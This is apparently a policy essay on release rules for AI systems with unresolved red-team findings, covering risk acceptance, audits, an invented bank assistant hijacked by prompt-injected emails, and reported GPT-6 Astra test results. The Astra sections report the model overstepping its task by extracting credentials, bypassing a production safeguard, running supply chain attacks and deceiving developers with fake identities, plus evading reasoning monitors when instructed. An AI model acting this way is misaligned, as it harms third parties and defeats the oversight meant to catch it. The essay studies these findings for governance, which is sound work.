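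Opponents reply that every release, even one with no open findings, imposes some risk on people who didn't agree to it, and that stopping a release can impose risks too. Suppose system B is live with a flaw that reveals any customer's balance. An update would fix that flaw but introduce another critical one that affects only a few accounts. A hard stop on the update would keep the worse version in service. If the bank also halted live systems with critical findings, it would have to take B down, which may be right for a chatbot but not for a system that people depend on in an emergency. A sensible hard stop therefore needs a narrow exception for updates that resolve a critical finding, reduce the overall danger and can't wait.

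The rule's remaining advantage is that it is clear. Developers know from the first day what would stop a release, and an auditor can check compliance with two lists and a date. Many of the alternatives are vague. OpenAI wrote in GPT-6 Astra's system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but Gizmodo notes that it didn't explain how to define the limit. Nobody can hold a company to an undefined limit, and its staff can't know when they have reached it.

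A hard stop is only as clear as the grades it relies on, though. The bank's two graders disagreed on eight findings, and each of those could delay a launch by weeks. Supporters can reply that a needless delay usually does less harm than a missed critical finding.

Test results are also uncertain because a model that can tell it is being tested might behave well only to pass. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated. Opponents can fairly say that an empty list of findings from such a model proves little, but that is no reason to ignore a finding that is on the list. A transcript of C sending $400 to a thief is good evidence however C behaves in the other tests.

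The best argument against blocking release over any unresolved critical finding is that no one has built a language model that resists every jailbreak. UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. A developer that grades universal jailbreaks as critical and follows this rule may never release another model.

The bank's developers can resolve the theft finding with controls on the payment server, even if the model still follows strangers' instructions. This approach works less well for a company that sells the model itself. When the harm is in the model's output, such as instructions for a weapon, there is no payment server between the model and the reader. Filters, monitoring and access limits only make successful attacks rarer, so the developer has to decide how much effort a jailbreak must take before it no longer counts as critical. In setting that threshold, the developer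 accepts a risk, even if it calls the decision something else.

Delay can also do harm, though how much varies a great deal. If C launches two months late, customers go on paying their own bills. In the same two months, patients might die at a hospital waiting for a system that catches dangerous drug combinations. Waiting isn't always safe, though supporters of a hard stop sometimes write as if it were. Still, a team that cites the harm from delay should have to estimate it and compare it with the harm from the finding over the same period.

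The last objection is that requiring zero open critical findings gives product teams an incentive to test less, because the easiest way to reach zero is to look less. Suppose C has three critical weaknesses. A deep test that finds each with a probability of 80% will miss all three, and so allow an immediate launch, only 0.8% of the time. A light test that finds each with a probability of 20% will miss all three 51% of the time. The product team can therefore greatly improve its chance of an immediate launch by cutting the test, which leaves customers exposed to all three weaknesses.

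Grading has a similar problem. Only critical findings stop the release, so downgrading one to high can turn a delay of weeks into a launch tomorrow. Requiring a dated repair plan for high findings makes this less tempting, since the team still has to do the repair. Supporters of the rule can also reply that the bank sets the minimum depth of testing for each tier and gives the product team no say in the test plan or the grades. These measures help, but they have to be in place before the rule takes effect. In an organisation where the product manager hires the testers and edits their report, a hard stop may do more harm than good by giving the testers a reason to hide what they find.

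On balance, the bank should adopt a hard stop for critical findings, with the exception for urgent updates, and keep the critical grade narrow enough that people take it seriously. The case for a hard stop is strongest for systems like C, where the harm falls on outsiders and the developers can remove it by changing what the system can do. It is weakest for developers of general models, who can't promise that nobody will ever find a universal jailbreak. A hard stop is also less disruptive than it sounds, because if the confirmation step isn't ready by the launch date, C can still launch on time without permission to transfer money.

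## Accepting a remaining risk formally

The release ban covers only critical findings, so the bank will still launch systems with less severe ones open. It can leave these findings in the tracker, where people may eventually stop reading them, or someone can accept each one in writing for a limited time. Written acceptance doesn't change the software, but after a theft, people can use the record to see who agreed to the risk, what they knew, and what they had promised to do about it.

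A risk acceptance should name one person as its owner, because a committee can agree to a risk without any member feeling responsible for it. The owner should see the highest success rate the testers reached and a list of what they didn't try. Any compensating controls should have their own test results. The acceptance also needs an expiry date, on which the bank has to decide again, and conditions that end it sooner.

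One of those conditions should be a new finding that could combine with the accepted one. According to OpenAI, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that looked useless until testers combined them with a hijacking technique. Anyone who had accepted those flaws as harmless would have had to withdraw that acceptance the same day.

### Who may sign

The product manager who wants to launch system C is the wrong person to accept a serious risk in it. The US Defense Department deals with this problem by requiring a more senior signature for a greater risk. Its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, has engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability. Conference slides from NDIA (2014), a defence industry association, quote the department's rule on who may then accept it:

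| Risk | Who may accept it |
|---|---|
| Low or medium | The program manager |
| Serious | An official at the level of program executive officer, who oversees several programs |
| High | The component acquisition executive, who heads acquisition for a whole service or agency |

A senior official has less at stake in any single program's deadline and can often fund a repair instead of accepting the risk. But senior officials also know less about the equipment and may sign whatever they are sent. The standard partly addresses this by requiring a representative of the equipment's users to agree formally before anyone accepts a serious or high risk, as AcqNotes, a reference site on defence procurement, explains.

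The signature has to come before the hazard can hurt anyone, including trial participants. According to NDIA, an acceptance holds only for a given configuration, way of operating and environment, and the same hazard may need several acceptances if the risk grows from one event to the next. If accident reports later show that the risk is higher than thought, the revised risk needs a new acceptance. For the bank, this would mean one signature for a pilot of system C with 200 staff and another for the public launch.

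US civilian agencies use a related procedure for computer systems. Under NIST's Risk Management Framework, a senior official must sign an authorisation to operate before a system can go into service. The official reads the security plan, the assessors' report and a list of unfixed weaknesses with a plan for each. Because the authorisation covers the whole system, the official can see the weaknesses' combined risk, which is easy to miss when different managers each accept one finding.

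FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for federal use, sets deadlines for such plans. It has traditionally given providers 30 days to fix a high-risk vulnerability, 90 for a moderate one and 180 for a low one. These deadlines now look generous beside the UK NCSC's December 2026 advice that organisations patch vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

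The bank can borrow from all of these. C's product manager could accept low findings, and the manager's director could accept medium ones. The head of retail banking could accept high findings, but only if the head of fraud, who deals with the victims, agrees. Nobody could accept a critical one. This is stricter than the military's rule, which lets someone accept even a high risk.

### The rules for AI

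US federal agencies that use high-impact AI must follow minimum practices, such as testing before deployment and human oversight. Under OMB's memorandum M-25-21, an agency's Chief AI Officer can waive one or more of these practices. Without a waiver, the agency must safely stop using the non-compliant AI, as *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* explains. Agencies must track the waivers, report them to OMB and disclose them to the public, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. A summary by the law firm Hunton, *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, adds that each waiver must include a justification.

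Publishing waivers is a strength, because an official who has to defend them in public will probably grant fewer. The choice of signatory is weaker. Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* lists appointing a Chief AI Officer among the steps for speeding up adoption, so the official whose job is to get AI into use also decides when to waive its safeguards. M-25-21 also doesn't require a more senior official to sign as the risk rises, whereas the military does.

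A waiver also differs from accepting a finding. Someone who accepts the theft finding in system C knows what the weakness is and how often the attack works, while an official who waives testing before deployment may never learn that there is a weakness.

In Europe, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice includes a commitment called systemic risk acceptance determination, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Under it, a developer sets criteria for acceptable risk, determines whether its model's risks meet them, and decides on that basis whether to proceed with developing, selling or using the model. The commitment could bind only the bank's supplier, since *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) excludes AI systems.

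Writing the criteria first serves the same purpose as a bug bar, since criteria are harder to change once they are written down. But the developer both writes and applies them, and a developer with lenient criteria could accept a great deal of risk. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published a template for the safety frameworks in which developers record decisions to accept risk. It includes a section on when the developer expects its models to reach higher risk tiers. This forecast is useful whenever a developer accepts a risk, because a tolerable model may have a more dangerous successor within months.

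The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, with powers that include demanding information, getting access to a model and recalling it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission may therefore read a developer's own signed acceptance of a remaining risk.

### An acceptance for system C

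The bank now wants to launch a build of system C that combines the filter with the confirmation step. The critical finding is closed, but the high one, about customers who confirm a thief's payment, is still open. The developers have promised a clearer confirmation screen by 1 March, and the bank would like to launch on 1 December, 90 days earlier. (All the figures for C are invented.)

After the testers adapted their email to the filter, C requested the payment in a quarter of attempts. The bank assumes that 2% of customers would confirm, so 0.25 × 0.02, or 0.5%, of attacks succeed. C reads 20,000 emails a day, and the fraud department estimates that 1 in 10,000 is an attack. That makes two attacks and 0.01 successes a day. Over the 90 days:

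expected thefts = 20,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.005 × 90 = 0.9

If the thefts are independent of each other, the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−0.9) = 59%

The head of retail banking would be accepting a risk that will probably lead to at least one theft, with a 23% chance of two or more. Since C can't transfer more than $500 at a time, the expected loss is at most 0.9 × $500, or $450, which is small for a bank.

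That reassuring figure depends on how many attacks arrive and how much each one can take, and either could change quickly:

| Case | Expected thefts in 90 days | Chance of at least one | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 0.9 | 59% | $450 |
| Attackers send 100 times as many emails | 90 | almost 100% | $45,000 |
| The bank removes the $500 cap, and thieves take $20,000 each time | 0.9 | 59% | $18,000 |
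| Both | 90 | almost 100% | $1.8 million |

Removing the cap multiplies the loss by 40 but leaves the chance of a theft unchanged, so a manager who looked only at the 59% wouldn't notice the difference.

A thief who succeeds once knows that the email works, so more attacks are likely and the thefts aren't independent. The bank would see more quarters with no thefts than the formula predicts, and a few with dozens. A thief who emailed 10,000 customers in a day could expect 50 payments of $500, or $25,000, which is over the bank's $20,000 cap on the expected loss from such an attack.

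The bank can't launch on those terms, so it brings back the daily limit of $5,000, this time on confirmed payments across all customers. But ten honest customers paying $500 each would also use up the limit, and C might have to stop making such payments by mid-morning. The limit is also less effective against steady theft than against a large theft in a single day, because a thief who took $5,000 every day would have $450,000 by 1 March.

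To catch a patient thief, the bank needs a condition for withdrawing its acceptance of the risk. If the estimate of 0.01 thefts a day is right, the chance of two or more in a given 30 days is about 4%. Two thefts within 30 days would therefore be good evidence that the estimate is wrong, and the bank should then withdraw its acceptance.

The success rate is the number to doubt most, and the supplier's figures can't establish it. Suppose that C runs on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in the company's own automated test, so 0.21% got through. In a test by the security company Gray Swan with 1,810 curated attacks, the estimated success rate was 8.5% when attackers had 15 attempts at each scenario. If the bank used 0.21% instead of the quarter its own testers measured, it would expect fewer than 0.01 thefts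 in 90 days. With 8.5%, it would expect about 0.3, some 40 times as many. Neither figure was measured on C with its own filter, prompt and tools.

The system card also shows why the confirmation step belongs on the payment server. In deliberately confusing office tasks, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised transactions 6.8% of the time. With written instructions about when to ask for approval, the rate fell only to 4.3%.

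The acceptance could then read like this:

> From 1 December to 1 March, the bank accepts the risk that a stranger's email leads system C to request a payment and the customer confirms it. Dana Reyes, head of retail banking, owns this decision, and the head of fraud agrees. It covers build 47 with the filter on, confirmation enforced by the payment server, and limits of $500 per transfer and $5,000 a day on confirmed payments. We expect about one theft and will refund any customer within one working day. The acceptance ends at once if two thefts occur within 30 days, if anyone changes the model, the tools or either limit, or if testers find an attack that succeeds more than 0.5% of the time. When the acceptance ends, early or on 1 March, the payment server will switch off confirmed payments unless a tester has recorded a successful retest of the new screen.

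The last sentence matters most. If the payments continued until somebody remembered to stop them, the expiry date would be only a suggestion.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI accepted a far larger risk when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days earlier, explains why. In one expert-led test, Astra built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer. OpenAI still judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

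That judgement covers two risks. One is that criminals use the model. OpenAI first offered the advanced cybersecurity functions only to a small group of testers, with a vetted programme for defenders planned next. It also trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% got past the model's refusals, so separate classifiers and later detection would have to catch them.

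The other risk is that the model attacks something unprompted while doing legitimate work. Restricting access to the cyber functions does little to prevent this, so OpenAI relies on training the model to stay within its task and on monitors that read its reasoning and can stop it. OpenAI said the monitors had become less dependable. It disclosed at release that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

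OpenAI's tests of Astra's conduct were mostly encouraging. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a credential and used it to read Slack messages, and in another it altered a script to get around a production safeguard. Astra was also flagged more often than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for credentials. Someone who accepted the risk based on the total alone would have missed this increase.

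UK AISI's results from a different test came out 25 days after the release. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the institute tested the model in a simulated environment before release, with the cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on, although that software was outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

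Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Anyone who lists human approval as a compensating control should check what the system does when no human answers.

The 29.2% result weakens OpenAI's evidence of the model's restraint. In the company's own trap tests, Astra had not tried to attack forbidden targets. OpenAI amended its system card on 9 September to stress that a clean result in such tests doesn't establish how the model behaves elsewhere. The 29.2% figure doesn't predict behaviour in ordinary use either, since OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block such attacks, and UK AISI warns that the model may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

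On 1 December, UK AISI published another set of results, from a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

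The test conditions favoured the attacker. UK AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was monitoring the network, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards.

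OpenAI's reply is fair but incomplete. The company had already rated Astra's abilities as Critical, so the December results don't contradict its decision, and a test with the safeguards off can't show whether they work. But the results do show how much depends on those safeguards, because if someone gets past them, the attack itself may cost a few hundred dollars.

OpenAI's acceptance is stronger than the bank's on evidence and controls. But *Path to Astra* doesn't name who made the judgement or set a date for reviewing it. The closest thing to a condition for withdrawal is the undefined limit on further loss of monitoring. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI would relax that limit only if it had new ways to verify that the model is behaving.

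A date would have been useful because circumstances are changing. Help Net Security reports that Haigh expects openly downloadable models to have comparable cyber abilities during 2027. After that, OpenAI's restrictions will protect people less, since a criminal could use another model. He also told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. If the bank accepted flaws in its ordinary servers years ago because exploiting them would take an expert several weeks, it should now reopen those decisions.

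### Accepting a risk for other people

The main objection to formally accepting a risk is that the person who signs isn't the person who gets hurt. Dana Reyes gets her launch, while a customer she has never met loses $500. Her arithmetic may be correct, but an average loss of $450 across the whole bank doesn't help someone who can't pay the rent that week. With GPT-6 Astra, the person who signs is even further from those harmed, because the open-source developers in UK AISI's simulation weren't using the model that deceived them.

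One reply is that the bank could disclose the risk by telling customers that criminals may try to send payment requests through C, and letting them turn its payments off. This comes close to consent for customers who read the notice and can easily refuse, but it does nothing for outsiders, who have no setting to turn off. Detailed disclosure can also help attackers, so the bank should describe the danger without publishing the working email. Even then, disclosing a risk isn't the same as getting permission to impose it. OpenAI published a long list of Astra's remaining failures, but a hospital with an old server didn't get any say in the release as a result.

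Liability goes further because it moves the loss from the victims to the company. If the bank must refund every theft, and takes the money from the retail division's budget, Reyes has a reason to care about the confirmation screen. Liability works well for system C, where losses are small and the payment log records each one, but not for harm that victims can't trace. If only half of the victims noticed the theft and complained, the bank would pay for half the damage and would invest too little in preventing it. Liability also fails when the damage exceeds the company's assets or when someone dies, since a refund can't undo a death.

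Requiring outside approval would take the decision to accept a remaining risk away from whoever profits from it. Current arrangements mostly don't require this. The EU code brings in outside evaluators, but the developer still decides whether to accept the risk. The US government was among Astra's first testers, according to *GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), but testing a model early doesn't in itself give a government the power to refuse its release.

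Governments can still intervene after a launch and overrule a developer that would have continued to accept a risk. The US Commerce Department did this over the reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, but it acted without an agreed scale of severity.

Outside approvers also have their own interests. In early September, the US Commerce Secretary said "we trust" Anthropic. Two days later, a Pentagon official said the company remained a supply chain risk, a label the same blog post attributes to the company's refusal to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Neither statement had much to do with test results. An approver should therefore have to apply published criteria and give reasons, as the bank's graders do.

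The remaining reply is that no one should have the authority to accept certain harms. The bank already takes this position on critical findings. But every system has some chance of contributing to a disaster, and a ban on accepting any chance of death would rule out most hospital software. A workable ban therefore has to specify how strong the evidence must be. For the bank, a demonstrated attack is enough. Similarly, a developer could refuse to release a model if testers had shown a repeatable way to get expert help with a mass-casualty weapon from the finished product. To release a model, the developer would not have to prove that no such way exists.

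These replies are strong enough to justify accepting the risk for system C. The loss per customer is small, the bank pays it back, and customers can opt out. The replies are much weaker for a model that could help break into strangers' networks, because the victims have no choice and may never learn what caused the damage. The case for an outside body with the power to refuse is strong there, even though existing bodies are imperfect.

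### Renewing an acceptance until it is permanent

Suppose 1 March arrives and the new confirmation screen isn't ready. There have been no thefts, so Reyes signs for another 90 days, and then another. Each time she sees the same figures, 0.9 expected thefts and $450. Over a full year, the expected total is 3.65 thefts and the chance of at least one is 97%, up from 59% for the first 90 days, but nobody ever decided to accept the risk for the full year.

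The quarter without thefts is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the bank's estimate is right, there is a 41% chance of no thefts in any given 90 days. C would have received about 180 attacks in that time. By the 3/n rule, 180 failed attacks in a row rule out only success rates above about 1.7%, so the true rate could still be more than three times the estimate Reyes relied on when she signed.

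Teams can also renew an acceptance without appearing to, by closing the finding, releasing build 48 and reopening the finding under a new number with another 90 days. A changed build needs a new acceptance, but the bank should count the time from the day testers first recorded the weakness and show the owner the total risk since then.

The bank could allow one renewal, signed by someone a level above the original signatory, and only if the developers have attempted a repair and the testers have attacked C again. If the screen still isn't ready when the renewal expires, the bank turns the payments off. This is harsh on a team with a good reason for the delay, but customers can pay their own bills in the meantime.

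Some risks will last as long as the product, since nobody knows how to guarantee that a language model will never follow a stranger's instructions. Repeatedly accepting such a risk on a temporary basis falsely implies that it will go away. The bank's board should instead decide once a year whether to keep the feature, after reviewing the thefts expected over the full year and with the head of fraud present.

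## Checking that the rule was kept

When system C launches, the bank files a release form reporting zero open critical findings. An auditor, business customer or regulator can't tell from that number whether the bank fixed every critical finding, tested less, or changed what it called critical. To find out, they have to reconstruct the decision from records made at the time.

### The evidence file

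The bank should be able to hand over:

- the risk tier, the reasons for it, who assigned it, and C's tools and permissions on that date
- the test plan with its exclusions, and the testers' timesheets
- the build, model version, system prompt, filters and permissions, both for the system that the testers attacked and for the one that customers got
- the severity table that applied when testing began
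- every finding, including closed, merged and rejected ones, with its first grade, its final grade and the date, author and reason for each change
- each retest's pass mark, the date when someone set it, and all the results, including failures
- each risk acceptance, with its owner, start date, expiry date and renewals
- the signed release decision.

Many of these records are useful only when compared with another record. The final grade means little without the first one, and a pass mark is much weaker evidence if it is dated after the retest. The final versions nearly always agree with each other, and an auditor who receives only those can confirm nothing more than that agreement.

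*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) offers a list of questions for planning and reporting an exercise, which an auditor can use as a second checklist. It includes points a release file could easily lack, such as the testers' instructions and incentives, whether anyone could reproduce the exercise, and who is accountable for the repairs.

The auditor should follow the records in both directions. Starting from the findings log, they can pick a finding and look for the transcripts and retest behind it. This exposes findings that the bank closed without evidence, but not findings that never reached the log. To catch those, the auditor has to start from the original test records. C's payment log for the test period contains every transfer that the testers' emails triggered, and each unauthorised transfer should lead to a finding. If $400 went to a tester's account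 and no finding mentions it, somebody lost the finding or removed it.

It's better to sort the log and read every finding whose grade fell, whose title changed, or that was closed without a retest than to read a random sample. If the log has 100 findings and someone wrongly downgraded five, a random sample of 20 will miss all five nearly a third of the time.

### Signs that a system passed only on paper

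| What a team can do | What gives it away | What would clear the team |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the grade | Downgrades cluster just before launch | Each one cites a new fact about the flaw |
| Call the finding a "known limitation" | An entry leaves the log and similar wording turns up in the user guide | The entry stays in the log with its grade |
| Exclude the dangerous part | The excluded part handles money or data, or the exclusion is newer than the plan | Another team tested that part, and its report is in the file |
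| Put the testers under the product team | The product manager approves their plan, pay or final report | The testers sent the same report directly to a risk officer |
| Release a newer model than the tested one | The version numbers differ | The testers repeated the affected tests on the new version |
| Retest until something passes | The file has one clean retest, but the timesheets show several | The failures are on file, with a new repair after each |

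Suppose that the graders lowered eight findings in 40 working days of testing, five of them in the last five days. If each downgrade were equally likely to fall on any day, at least five would happen in the last five days only about once in 800 times. The clustering is probably not a coincidence, but it may still be honest. The bank applies the higher grade while two graders disagree, and the graders may settle their disagreements in one meeting at the end, which would lower several grades together. The auditor has to read the five reasons to see whether each gives a fact that someone can check, such as "The attacker needs a password, see transcript 31", or only an opinion about the table, such as "unlikely in practice".

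Publishing a product's limitations is a good habit and isn't suspicious in itself. It becomes a problem when a team rewords a finding as a limitation and leaves out the harm. For example, "C may occasionally act on content in emails" could be the theft finding with no mention of the money.

Version differences also affect frontier developers. UK AISI couldn't verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. That is slightly too strong, because OpenAI cites other outside testers, but their results also reached the public through OpenAI. METR (2026) lists the final checkpoint, the finished version of the model, among the things it received for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. A buyer can compare that statement with what the developer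 released.

### An invented log with no open critical findings

Imagine a less careful version of the bank. Its testers attack build 46 of system C in October and November, and it releases build 49, which runs on a newer model, on 1 December. The severity table and the retest plan are the ones described earlier. This is the log on launch day:

| No. | Finding | First grade | Grade at launch | Status | Reason on file |
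|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hidden text in an email makes C pay a stranger | Critical | Critical | Closed 20 November | 50 clean runs of the original email |
| 2 | An email makes C forward a customer's bank statements to a stranger | Critical | High, from 27 November | Accepted until 1 March | "Works only 6% of the time" |
| 3 | An attached PDF makes C replace the account number of an existing payee | Critical | None | "Known limitation" from 28 November | "Inherent to language models" |
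| 4 | Payments through an outside processor skip the customer's confirmation | None | None | Out of scope | "Third-party system" |
| 5 | Some customers confirm a thief's payment | High | High | Accepted until 1 March | Signed by the heads of retail banking and fraud |
| 6 | C reveals its system prompt | Low | Low | Open | No secrets in the prompt |

Filtering this log for "Critical" and "Open" returns no results, so the release form is accurate, but the bank has still broken its rule.

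Finding 1 never passed the planned retest, with its new variants and informed attackers. The testers only sent one old email another 50 times.

The table has no exception for a low success rate, so finding 2 is still Critical, and nobody at the bank may accept a critical finding.

Moving finding 3 to another list didn't fix it. The next time the customer pays that bill, the money goes to the thief, and the payment server doesn't require confirmation because the customer has already set up the bill.

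The auditor can grade finding 4 from the tester's written record and the bank's own table, even if the bank argues that it was never critical because nobody graded it. If a stranger's email can trigger a payment that skips confirmation, someone can take money without anyone else acting, which makes the finding Critical.

The acceptance of finding 5 has two proper signatures and an expiry date, but it ended before the launch unless both signatories signed again for build 49. An acceptance covers a particular configuration, and the developers changed the model after build 46.

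A better line on the release form would count every finding ever graded critical, except those that passed their planned retest on the released build and those downgraded because of new facts. It would list ungraded findings next to the total. In this case, the form would have shown three unresolved critical findings and one ungraded finding, and anyone signing it would have noticed them.

### What developers have disclosed

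Outsiders have rarely had access to a log like this for a major model. Feffer and colleagues compared six early red-teaming exercises using what the organisers had published. Microsoft tested Bing Chat, OpenAI tested GPT-4, DeepMind tested Gopher, and Anthropic tested two versions of Claude. The sixth exercise was a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON.

One of Anthropic's exercises looked for risks to national security, while most exercises had a broad aim such as finding "harmful" behaviour. The methods differed even more. Some organisers picked experts, some recruited crowds, and some had language models attack other language models. Crowd testers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two of the exercises lasted six or seven months before release. Some testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so they may not have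 tried more difficult attacks.

Reporting followed no standard. Organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour for only three exercises, and the full set of attacks, 38,961 in all, for only one of those. None gave the complete cost. Every exercise found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. The releases may still have been justified, since the developers also described ways to reduce the harm. But Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell from the published details whether the developers had dealt with the risks sufficiently.

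They also reviewed 104 research papers and found little agreement on what red teaming is. Sixty-nine of the papers dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that hardly anyone would defend, such as leaked private data. Graders have far more to disagree about when a log is full of the first kind.

This is why Feffer and colleagues warned of security theatre. If "we red-teamed it" can describe either half an hour of crowd work or half a year of expert attacks, a company can use the phrase to reassure a regulator while revealing almost nothing about its testing. They still saw value in the work, noting that every exercise exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They also cited an older warning that red teaming "is not an audit" and that people who treat it as one may share less about the weaknesses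 they find. An auditor can reduce this danger by judging what the bank did with its findings and never holding a long list of them against the testers.

The later evidence on disclosure is patchy and comes largely from the companies and their evaluators. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers, and said it reports on their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". Another company preferred not to name its testers. A buyer who doesn't know who the testers were can't check their independence or ask them what they left out.

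Evaluators have begun to describe the limits on their own work. METR disclosed that it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives the exact dates of the assessment and states that, except where noted, the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions. These disclosures help a reader decide how far to trust a report, but a buyer would still need the grades and retests to check whether a release rule was kept.

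### Who may check, as of late 2026

The newest arrangements for outside checks mostly apply to companies that develop models, so they would reach the bank's supplier sooner than the bank.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, could request a particular finding and its retest under the Commission's power to demand information about general-purpose models. But it supervises models, so it would have no reason to open the log for system C.

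Illinois will be the first US state to require annual outside audits. Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires them of developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, as Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* explains. From 2028, these developers must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor each year to check that they comply. New York requires only one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough, according to NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

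The Illinois audit mainly checks policy. It covers individual findings only if the developer's framework makes a promise about them. The auditor has to examine the log if a developer promises never to release a model with an unresolved critical finding, but the minutes of one meeting might be enough if it promises only to "consider" red-team results. The law may therefore reward vague promises, although from January 2027 it also bans materially false statements about compliance.

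TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The objection has some merit for a phrase like "adequate mitigation", but very little for a rule with a fixed severity table and a numerical retest. The maximum penalty is $3 million per violation, which is 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company with this duty.

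The public will see redacted summaries of the audits. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the state's emergency management agency and attorney general will get the full reports, but Hunton's description suggests they may get only the redacted summaries. A regulator with only a summary couldn't reconstruct how a release decision was made.

Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes AB 1405, a September 2026 law that sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may check whether a company's AI controls meet state law. These auditors can't review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for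 at least ten years. The bill gave the state until January 2029 to open the registry, according to CalMatters, but an order from the governor moved the deadline up to 2027.

An audit under AB 1405 can cover individual findings, because the report must give the results, the remedy for each deficiency and the limits of the audit. The report must also cover whether the company followed its own safety standards, which could include a release rule. But neither AB 1405 nor its companion law, SB 813, requires anyone to have an audit. Companies have an incentive to get one under SB 813, because a court may treat it as relevant if someone sues over harm from a model.

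Six large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection work, and to have a board committee ensure that the company fixes the problems found. The committee could track a single finding until it is fixed, but the outsider assesses the controls in general. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so two companies could both comply with audits of very different depth.

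Evaluators embedded in a developer might see the most. Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. METR could probably use this access to trace individual red-team findings. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier of access work on narrow questions and need permission to publish.

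Financial ties complicate this kind of checking. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, and according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

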